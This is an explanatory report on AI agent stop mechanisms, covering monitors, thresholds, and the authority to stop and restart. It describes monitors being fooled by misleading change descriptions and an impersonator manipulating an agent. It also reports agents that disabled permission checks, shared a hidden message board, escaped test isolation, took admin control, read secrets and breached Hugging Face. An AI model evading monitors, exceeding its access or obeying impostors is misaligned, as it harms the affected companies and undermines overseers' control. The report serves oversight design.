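The company could also use a less disruptive way of stopping the agent. If wrongly blocking one action does a hundredth as much harm as wrongly ending the agent's program, a missed stop then does 1,000 times as much harm as a false one. The company can therefore justify blocking the action at every alarm, even though it could not justify ending the program each time. This is the reason for having several thresholds, with the mildest response at the lowest.

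### What Anthropic has published about its guardians

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a guardian that monitored its staff's coding agents. For more than 90% of employees, Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the agents' code edits and commands. Each time, it read everything the agent had done up to that point, so it covered more than 10% of the actions. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model discarded the common kinds of false alarm, and a third step summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries, along with about 20 full transcripts a week.

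Anthropic tested the first stage on simulated attacks:

| Test material | Attacks | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks, with tool results written by an older Claude model | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by scholars working with Apollo Research, a safety laboratory | 46 | 98% |
| Real transcripts, edited by hand to include an attack | 5 | 5 of 5 |

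The edited transcripts are probably closest to real use, but there were only five. A guardian that caught only 60% of such attacks would catch all five about 8% of the time. In actual use, neither the guardian nor the staff found any action that would have contributed significantly to the kinds of sabotage Anthropic was looking for. Nearly all of the 10,000 weekly flags were therefore false alarms about sabotage, though some may have pointed to lesser misbehaviour.

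GovAI objects that these rates describe only the first stage. The second model can discard an attack that the guardian flags, and Anthropic did not test that filter. The chance of catching an attack is the product of four numbers: the share of actions the guardian reads, the share of attacks it flags, the share of those that survive the filter, and the share of those that a person then recognises. If these were 25%, 91%, 80% and 80%, the system would catch about 15% of attacks. Only the 91% comes from Anthropic's tests. GovAI wants companies to publish the other numbers, along with the time between an attack and its detection. It also criticises OpenAI's report that its monitor flags everything employees have flagged independently, because employees may notice only the obvious cases.

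Guardians read anywhere from all of the output from some common coding agents down to 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report. They read 0.2% of the traffic from other tool use through Anthropic's internal interface. If the sampling is random, there is an 82% chance that the guardian reads none of 100 requests an agent makes there. According to the blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in this category. About 50 cases a week now reach a person.

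ai.rud.is also recounts that a member of staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March 2026. They found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed only some of them. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledged errors in the company's monitoring, among other processes, and called its standard of rigour insufficient for more capable future models. So the 91% is useful evidence that a model can recognise an attack put in front of it, but it says much less about how many attacks Anthropic would catch.

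### Predicting harm a few steps ahead

A guardian that judges one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. Suppose an agent reads customer records, saves them to a file and then emails the team a summary that includes the raw records. Each step looks ordinary, but together they leak the data. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, tried to predict such violations before the last step.

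Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only rise, so an agent that has read a password keeps the higher sensitivity rating even if it reads only public data afterwards. Twelve fixed rules turn these three measures into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 recorded runs to count how often agents moved from each level to each of the others in a single step. These counts give a table of one-step probabilities, P, and raising P to the power h gives the chance of reaching a violation within h steps.

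The monitor looks up this chance before each action and intervenes if it exceeds a threshold. The lookup takes less than a microsecond and gives the monitor an estimate of p from past runs. The estimates differ greatly by type of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, but in system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level.

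On 72 further runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each action separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. When it could also see the three most recent actions, it caught slightly more violations but flagged nearly half of the safe runs.

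Most of the monitor's success may come from identifying the kind of task the agent had. In the full collection, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, but only 6 of the other 157 runs did. The monitor did no better than a crude rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run from the start, which would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%).

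The definition of a violation also inflates the figures. The monitor can detect that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the email contained any. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of their violations may be emails from which the agent had properly removed the sensitive data. More than half of the test runs were also violations, a rate no company would tolerate. If only one run in 1,000 were a violation, about 0.8% of alarms would be correct at the same detection rates.

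Dhodapkar and Pishori found that the monitor worked well with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5. By the stopping rule, that range suits a company for which a missed stop does 1 to 1.5 times as much harm as a false one. They leave the choice to whoever runs the agent, and suggest a lower threshold for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

### Guardians can be persuaded

An agent's explanation of its work can mislead a guardian that reads it. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that review proposed code changes. Each change reversed a real security fix in open-source software, bringing back a known flaw, and came with one of 15 kinds of misleading description. The code stayed the same across descriptions, so any difference in the decision came from the description. Eight models could inspect the code before approving or rejecting each of about 1,000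 changes.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more of the changes under every description. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Grok Code Fast rejected fewer than 40% under the three most persuasive descriptions, and only about half even under the least persuasive. General ability seems to explain this gap better than the split between proprietary and open-weight models that Melo and colleagues describe, since three of the five weaker models are proprietary. This is a problem for anyone building a guardian, because a model that has to read every action needs to be fast and cheap, and several of the weaker reviewers are the small, cheap versions.

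The reviewers did worst when a description relied on something outside the code, such as an earlier approval they could not look up. They did better when they could see that the description did not match the change. GLM-5 was most vulnerable to claims of earlier approval, yet when the changes it had approved on that basis came with other descriptions, it rejected over 80% of them. It could recognise the flaws but accepted an unproven reason to ignore them. Melo and colleagues recommend that a reviewer list the claims in a description, then check each against the code, the tests or an independent record.

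The experiment probably exaggerates some of the differences. Melo and colleagues kept only changes that Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had approved in a first round, which biases the test against those two models. The instructions did not mention security, whereas a guardian's would. The test also included no harmless changes, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

One defence is to hide the agent's explanations from the guardian and show it only what the agent did. Anthropic tested its guardian on the 37 simple attacks with and without the agent's messages, and the guardian caught every attack both ways. But these attacks were too easy to show what the guardian loses when it can't see the messages. At Fennimore, the agent's messages might include the only mention of the engineer's permission to use live records.

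### When the guardian and the agent share a model

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to watch agents that ran on its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Using closely related models is convenient, but models with similar training are likely to make similar mistakes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Fennimore's agent wrongly concludes once in every 100 tasks that it may use any password it finds in the company's files. An unrelated guardian that accepts this conclusion 10% of the time would miss the error in one task in 1,000, while a guardian built on the same model that accepts it 60% of the time would miss it in six. A second check catches fewer errors when it tends to fail in the same cases as the first.

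The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July suggest how this could happen. The company had told its models that the test environment was simulated. Anthropic thinks that when the models found evidence that they were on the real internet, they may have interpreted it as consistent with a simulation. A guardian with the same training, instructions and evidence might well have reached the same conclusion. Tests with simulated attacks would not reveal this weakness, because they measure whether the guardian recognises deliberate sabotage, not whether it notices a mistake that seems reasonable to it.

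Choosing a guardian model from another company should help, but an unrelated guardian that is easy to fool may be worse than a related one that is hard to fool. The company running the agent could use both, since different models are fooled by different things. In Melo and colleagues' test, when harmful changes came with descriptions that appealed to urgency, Grok Code Fast rejected only 10% of them, while DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%. If either guardian can stop the agent, however, the company gets false alarms from both.

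### Limits that need no detection

ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which no guardian could have helped. An employee whose AI use was outside the monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion itself was what alerted people. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

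A control of this kind forbids certain actions, or requires a person's approval for them, whatever the agent's reasons, and does not estimate p. Trading firms have used such limits for decades. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes automated controls before, during and after each trade as the main way these firms have governed trading algorithms.

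Fennimore could let its agent refund up to $50 to a customer and up to $1,000 a day in total, and require approval for anything more. The company could then lose at most $1,000 a day in unapproved refunds, even if the agent is malicious and fully deceives the guardian. Without the daily limit, the agent could pay out $50,000 in 1,000 refunds of $50. Fixed limits cap L in the stopping rule, which makes it reasonable to tolerate more suspicion before stopping the agent.

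Aldridge and Krawciw consider such rules necessary but insufficient, because the rules constrain what a system may do but do not show whether it still behaves as it did when the firm approved it. Their paper cites simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trading agents learned to keep their profits above competitive levels without any agreement or communication. Every trade could be within the limits. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore also propose a kill switch that responds to signals of uncertainty inside the model rather than to the confidence it reports. This switch again depends on detection, which can produce false alarms.

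Fixed limits also fail if someone sets them up incorrectly. In the July incidents, the tests were supposed to run without internet access, but an outside company had left the connection open. Anthropic now wants testers to check the isolation before every evaluation and to use a monitor that ends the exercise if a model exceeds its permitted scope.

### Should the guardian wait for a person?

Supporters of automatic stops can point out that people are slow and often judge no better than the guardian. An agent can delete a database before a responder has read the alarm. People who see many harmless requests also stop looking closely. Anthropic found that its employees' review of agents' commands seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost none of the commands they saw were malicious. In a separate process, human reviewers dismissed some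 correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Even someone who sees the danger and is allowed to act may fail to. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. A sensor that stopped the escalator would not have depended on anyone taking responsibility.

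The first argument for human confirmation is the number of false alarms. A company whose guardian halts 1,000 harmless agents a day will probably raise the threshold until the guardian catches very little, or switch it off. Automatic stops also let outsiders disrupt the company, since anyone who can make ordinary work look suspicious can halt it. And a person can find out things that the guardian cannot learn by rereading the command. For example, a phone call to the engineer who set the task could change the estimated chance that the copying is harmful from 1% to almost 0% or almost 100%.

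Stopping a model during training raises a further difficulty. If the model loses reward when the guardian stops it, it may learn to evade detection as well as to avoid the behaviour the guardian is meant to detect. Anthropic modified its classifier for training environments to avoid encouraging evasion. Asking a person first would not solve the problem by itself, because a stop ordered by a person could have the same effect.

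The argument about slowness is strongest for actions that are quick and impossible to undo, and the argument about false stops is strongest when the stop would do a lot of harm. For many actions, a company can avoid choosing between them by letting the guardian hold the action automatically and leaving any larger stop to a person. Fennimore's guardian should block the copy command at 2:10 without waking anyone first, since wrongly blocking it would do little harm. But it should not end the program mid-task on a 1% suspicion, because that could corrupt the invoices. If the guardian pauses the agent and nobody answers the page, Fennimore can keep the agent paused until someone does. This rule, pause by default, delays the work but prevents the copying while the responder sleeps.

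## Which people may stop a system, and who may restart it?

If Fennimore's guardian pauses the agent at 2:10 a.m. and nobody answers the page, someone has to decide in the morning whether the agent may resume. The responder can pause the agent and the manager can overrule a stop, but the company has no rule about who may restart it. It also hasn't decided whether a customer-service clerk who spots a wrong invoice may halt the agent. The rules for older technologies differ, mostly according to how easy the danger is to see and how risky it is to stop.

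### Escalators, refineries and trains

Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is easy to see and stopping the machine usually makes riders safer. But needless stops can injure riders, so London's railway byelaws, as Perez notes, allow a fine for using emergency equipment without reasonable cause. It may also be impossible to hold anyone responsible afterwards when everyone nearby had the power to act.

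At a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can be dangerous, US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", who follow written procedures. But the first person to notice a leak may be a maintenance worker. Federal law gives that worker only the right to refuse work that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure them.

California narrowed this gap with a refinery rule that took effect in October 2017. CalChamber's *Oil Refineries Focus of New Process Safety Management Regulation* (2017) gives a chemical release and fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery on 6 August 2012 as the background to the rule. Under the text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, any employee, including a contractor's, may recommend shutting down all or part of a process because of a safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown,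 and the rule does not require anyone else's approval. The employer must document recommendations and shutdowns, so an operator who turns down a recommendation knows that investigators may read it later. A bill in the 2025–26 session, SB 966, would require employers to have the same stop-work procedures by April 2027, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

Stopping one train affects the trains around it. In 1868, British law gave passengers a way to contact the crew but not to apply the brakes. According to Perez, the passenger alarm on current carriages applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who may stop at once or continue to the next platform so that people can get off safely.

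Railway staff had wider powers. London's Metropolitan Railway required drivers, guards and gatekeepers, among others, to carry detonators. They clipped these small explosive charges to the rail, and a passing wheel set them off. Under the railway's 1898 rule book, a driver who heard one had to stop and then treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger.

Letting one person raise the alarm and another decide what to do works only if the first person knows that somebody has heard. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers so, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track. At Fennimore, a clerk who reports wrong invoices and hears nothing back might try something drastic, such as asking a colleague to switch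 off the billing server.

### What carries over to AI agents

The refinery's division of authority suits agents well. Clerks, accountants and customers may notice damage that the guardian has missed, but few would know how to stop a billing job without corrupting it. Fennimore could let any of them recommend a stop, let the responder order one, and record both the recommendations and the orders.

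The escalator's rule applies less well to AI agents, because the danger is often invisible. A bystander can see a trapped scarf, but not whether the engineer had permission to copy customer records. A rider also has to be beside the escalator to press the button, while a message ordering an agent to stop can come from anywhere.

Sometimes the person present has no access to the system. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person at home is a child without an account. An agent that controls physical equipment should probably have an ordinary switch that anyone present can use, if cutting the power is safe.

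AI systems also don't yet have a good counterpart to the refinery's qualified operator. A refinery unit may stay much the same for years, so an operator can get to know it well. Fennimore's on-call engineer may never have shut down this agent, and the model may have changed since anyone last did. Practice shutdowns on the test server would help, but the engineer would still control only part of the system, since other companies run the model and the servers.

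### How many people should have to agree?

Suppose three people see every alarm and judge it independently. Each fails to order a needed stop 30% of the time and orders an unneeded one 1% of the time.

If any one of the three may stop the agent, the group misses a needed stop only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. A false stop happens when at least one person wrongly decides to stop the agent, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. If two must agree, the group misses a needed stop when at least two people miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. A false stop then requires at least two people to be wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

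| Who must order the stop | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 30% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 2.97% |
| Any two of three | 21.6% | 0.03% |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.0001% |

To choose between the rules, Fennimore also has to know how many alarms are real. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 are. Letting any one person stop the agent leads to about 3 missed stops and 294 false ones. Requiring two people leads to about 22 missed stops and 3 false ones. The first rule avoids 19 missed stops but adds 291 false ones, so it is worthwhile if a missed stop costs more than about 15 times as much as a false one. With the earlier figures of $100,000 for a data leak and $1,000 for a false stop, one person should be enough.

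All of this assumes that the three people judge independently, but people who read the same misleading log may well make the same mistake. The rule also causes more false stops as the group grows. If 100 employees could each stop the agent, and each had a 1% chance of doing so wrongly, a harmless agent would face a 63% chance of a false stop. Letting all 100 recommend a stop but only one operator decide avoids most of this. However, if that operator fails to act on 30% of the correct recommendations, the agent keeps running in those cases.

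### Should stopping be easy and restarting hard?

People often advise making a system easy to stop and hard to restart. The arithmetic supports this when a missed stop is much worse than a false one. Suppose the same three people later review a request to restart the agent. Each overlooks a remaining fault 30% of the time and objects to a safe restart 1% of the time. If any one of them can restart the agent, a faulty agent is restarted 65.7% of the time. If all three must approve, this falls to 2.7%, and they hold up 2.97% of safe restarts. The last two figures match those for letting any one person stop the agent, because in both cases one objection is enough to keep it from running.

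Even requiring all three to agree gives limited protection against someone who keeps asking. If the three made a fresh, independent judgement each time, ten requests to restart a faulty agent would have a 24% chance of succeeding at least once. Fennimore should therefore ask for new evidence with each request, such as proof that someone has changed the old database password.

Aviation offers a well-developed example. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before any finding about the cause. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. After two battery incidents in 2013, it let the Boeing 787 resume flying once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. Neither return to service depended on a fixed date or on finishing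 the accident investigation. Perez notes that regulators grounded the 737 MAX on preliminary signs of danger but required proof that the risk was gone before releasing it.

He found no counterpart in AI law. None of the forty governance instruments he surveyed specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need. The models Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 did return in stages, after the company trained a classifier to block the demonstrated way around their safeguards. But those steps were specific to that dispute, and the next company to withdraw a model will have no settled procedure to follow.

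The two halves of the advice can also conflict. Making restarts harder makes every false stop more disruptive, and people who know that a stop will lose a day's work may hesitate to order one. If each of the 294 false stops takes five minutes to undo, Fennimore loses about 25 hours. If each takes four hours, it loses nearly 1,200. MuleSoft's argument for instant undo, described earlier, amounts to an argument for easy restarts.

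Fennimore could make the restart depend on the reason for the stop. If the engineer confirms that the agent had permission to copy the records, the responder should be able to lift the pause without anyone else's approval and log the decision. If the agent used a password that nobody had given it, someone should first fix the problem, and a person who neither set the task nor needs the invoices should approve the restart. Because the manager wants the billing finished by the end of the month, the manager should not be the only person who can overrule the stop.

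### When the stop itself is dangerous

In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Its engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters reasonably shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. With the engine off, the air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

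Making a system like this easy to stop is a bad idea if it means letting anyone cut the power. If a false stop does half as much harm as a missed one, then by the same arithmetic as before, requiring two people does less harm overall unless more than about 7% of alarms are real. But requiring a second person only makes dangerous stops rarer. It doesn't make them safer, and it delays the stops that the company needs.

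Often the company can provide a gentler stop instead, just as some railway passenger alarms let the train continue to the next platform. Fennimore's agent could finish the database change it is making and then accept no more work. Any employee could safely trigger this kind of stop, but only a trained responder could end the program partway through a change.

A slow restart can be dangerous too. If an agent controlled the cooling in a warehouse full of medicines, keeping everything off until three people had met could spoil the stock. The safe state would be cooling under an ordinary thermostat, which the company would need to install beforehand. The company could then take as long as it liked to restart the agent.

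### Impostors, insiders and rivals

The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways deter this with fines, which work only if staff can identify the culprit. Fines may not deter someone who sends an AI agent a false stop order from another country.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) records what can happen when an agent decides for itself whom to obey. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had email, files, accounts on the chat service Discord, and few restrictions. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash refused the researcher's requests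 because the permanent user ID behind the name had not changed.

In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier suspicion and accepted the name as proof of identity. It complied with requests to shut down the system, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and give someone else administrative access. Comparing the user ID with the owner's would have exposed the impostor. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions, but they note that this protects the agent only on Discord. The case shows that an impostor can use the same false identity in one conversation both to stop an agent and to take control of it, though a single agent in a laboratory can't show how common the problem is.

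A saboteur may also use one agent to stop others. In another case from the study, Ash relied on a shared document that an outsider could edit. After the outsider changed it, Ash tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the chat server. At Fennimore, a rival could profit from a needless shutdown on the last day of the month, when the invoices go out.

Insiders are a different problem because their credentials are real. If 30 employees could each shut down the agent, and each account had a 2% chance of being misused in a year, the chance of at least one misuse that year would be 45%. With three employees, it would be about 6%. Requiring two people to approve a long or company-wide shutdown would reduce the risk much further. For a brief pause, recording who ordered it and making it easy to reverse is probably enough.

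### Checking a stop order without delaying it

An agent cannot easily verify a stop order on its own. The order arrives as text, and the sender can put any name on it. The agent may also be able to edit its own record of who is in charge, as Ash could. A model inclined to finish its task can dismiss a genuine order as a forgery. A reliable way to check solves only part of the problem, because some of the models that Biyani and colleagues tested confirmed that a request was genuine and still did not stop.

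Perez therefore wants a separate system to verify who sent the order, check that this person may order that kind of stop, and carry it out. Fennimore's responder would log in with their own credentials to a control program, which would check their permissions and cut the agent's access without any input from the model.

If the responder needs four minutes to find a laptop, log in and confirm the login on a phone, and the agent needs three minutes to copy the records, the stop comes too late. The login service may also be down, possibly because of something the agent did. Requiring a second person adds to the delay. If each of three people independently has a 50% chance of answering within ten minutes, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will, but only a 50% chance that at least two will.

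The checks can be lighter where a false order would do less harm. Fennimore could let any employee pause the agent for 15 minutes through an ordinary company login, and ask for stronger proof before anyone extends the pause, revokes credentials or ends the program. An impostor with a stolen login could waste only 15 minutes, provided the control program blocked further pauses from that account until the responder had confirmed that the first was justified. A restart should need the strongest proof, because anyone who can fake a restart order can undo everybody else's stop, and waiting seldom does much damage once the system is in a safe state.

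### Microsoft's case for human authority

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its own AI models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, compared it to a constitution for future models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

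The code is about how a model should behave, so it can't replace an outside stop. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for outside controls in October. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his argument that companies should treat advanced models like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence. He wants limits on what a model can reach, tamper-proof records of what it does, and audits that don't depend on the model under review. In his view, someone with the proper authority must be able to "pause or shut down" a model at any point in its work.

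Nadella also argues that a company using a model remains responsible, whatever assurances the model's maker gives. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) emphasises this point too. Microsoft sells cloud and security software, so it stands to gain if customers buy their controls separately from their models. The argument is still sound, because Fennimore knows which databases its agent may touch and the model's developer does not. But "pause or shut down" combines two very different actions. A person should always be able to pause Fennimore's agent, but shutting it down halfway through a change to the billing tables could do more harm than letting the change finish.

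### When the user, the operator and the developer disagree

Deciding that humans should have authority over a system leaves open which humans should have it. At Fennimore, the user is the engineer who set the task, the operator is Fennimore itself, and the developer is the company that trained the model. Each knows and controls different things.

A reasonable rule is that each party may stop the part it is responsible for, and none may force another to continue. The engineer may end their own task but not a colleague's. Fennimore may stop any of its agents, even if the engineer objects. The developer may stop supplying a model it has found to be dangerous, even if Fennimore wants to keep using it, but it should have no power to restart an agent that Fennimore has stopped. European law gives the operator a similar role. As Perez explains, a company using a high-risk AI system must in some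 circumstances suspend its own use and tell the provider, but it cannot decide whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

Under this rule, an agent resumes only when everyone with a stop in force has lifted it, so any one of the three can prevent a restart. This matters most with the developer, whose stop may affect thousands of companies at once. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that such a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Where the danger allows, the developer should first restrict the risky use or give customers time to finish what their agents are doing. A government may be able to overrule all three.

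People outside this group can also have good reasons to object. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and made increasingly large demands until Ash agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users. Ash's owner then told it that it could stay, and it did. The owner was right to keep the service running for other users, but the complaint about the names was justified too. An owner who can end a dispute with one message can ignore a complaint that deserves an answer. The refinery rule addresses this risk by requiring employers to answer written hazard reports in writing within 30 days.

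## Do people stop the system when an alarm reaches them?

A person with the authority to stop an agent can see an alarm and let the agent continue. Staff at OpenAI did this on 27 June 2026, two weeks before agents the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a detailed timeline, so more is known about this case than about most.

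### The warnings before the breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a closed test environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in the shared store of software components mentioned earlier. The notes grew into a message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission, and around then an internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access.

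On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious probing inside the research network. The responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym and found that they were using the store as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders knew this.

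Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store and it went down. The next day responders found the break-in, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the store, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Many of the agents' runs had also ended early on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. OpenAI did not stop the attack, because it did not know about it. On 17 July, after Hugging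 Face had announced a security incident, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

OpenAI's staff did stop the agents' later activity inside the company's own network. A security tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Before then, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its agents. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that ran on that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version of the model and shut that down too.

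### What the responders knew and what they could have done

On 27 June the responders correctly identified which agents were causing the alarm and roughly what they were doing. Knowing the source may have made the activity seem less alarming, because hacking is expected during a hacking test. Fennimore's responder could make the same mistake at 2:10 a.m. by tracing the copy command to the invoice task and going back to bed without checking whether anyone had permitted the copying.

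Past experience may also have encouraged staff to patch gaps rather than stop the agents. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee who told TIME that models had broken out of test environments before and that staff always tried to patch the gaps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. A security team's job is to close gaps, so it has less reason to ask why the agents keep looking for them or whether the agents should be running at all.

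The information also failed to reach the people who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating, although responders in the same company had identified the board eight days earlier. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but the agents soon made another.

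OpenAI interrupted the tests on 5 July, with better evidence than it had on 27 June, and restarted them two days later. A stop on 27 June followed by the same kind of repair might have delayed the attack by only a few days. The restart was at least as serious a mistake as the earlier decision to continue, and OpenAI has not said who approved it or what evidence they required.

OpenAI also hasn't made clear what authority the on-call staff had in June. It says they "advised", which could mean that they had the power to stop the test themselves or that someone else made the final decision. OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, so these rights were probably unclear at the time. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees had warned executives months earlier,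 and were told that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. It is not known whether the on-call staff felt this pressure to keep going on 27 June.

Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. This is a serious gap because the lesson of the case depends on what the responders thought. Better information would have helped if they thought the activity was harmless, but not if they thought it was dangerous and expected trouble for halting an important test. The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues can't settle the matter, because it examined the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and OpenAI's own response was outside its remit.

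### The 30-minute procedure

OpenAI's new procedure has two separate 30-minute limits. The first is for raising the alarm. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces something concerning. The system may not surface the activity until some time after the activity began.

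The second limit applies only to the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary. These alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The teams have 30 minutes from the page to show conclusively that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity concerned. They may also end the experiment before the 30 minutes are up.

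Suppose the system flags an attempted escape at 2:10 a.m. If OpenAI meets its goal, the page goes out to staff by 2:40, and they must clear the alarm or pause "the relevant activity" by 3:10. That presumably means the training run or test that triggered the alarm, so other agents using the same model could keep running.

People have to pause the work themselves, and if nobody answers the page, the procedure as OpenAI describes it does not yet stop anything. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a report on the August findings, instead says that unresolved issues will "automatically pause the work". The company is working on software to end tests when staff don't respond, and it eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, gives both limits correctly but doesn't mention that the second is reserved for the most severe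 alerts.

OpenAI requires the monitoring during training and tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. For the Astra models, which are more powerful, it requires the monitoring whenever they use tools.

Under this procedure, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03 on 19 July if that alarm had counted as severe and they had kept to both limits. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, about 100 minutes later.

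Its effect on the June decision is harder to predict. The alarm on 27 June was accurate, so under a strict reading the responders could not have called it a false positive and should have paused the test. But tired staff might use "false positive" to mean "real, but nothing to worry about". OpenAI could prevent this by asking them to record who permitted the activity and why.

### Would the new monitoring have caught the agents?

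OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors check a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI was already using them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach.

A test on old records can show that a monitor recognises known behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI studied what had happened and then improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour. OpenAI would have stronger evidence if it froze the monitor and then tested it on attacks that its designers had never seen. It would also need to publish how often the monitor pages staff about harmless work, since a monitor that flagged everything would have caught these agents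 too.

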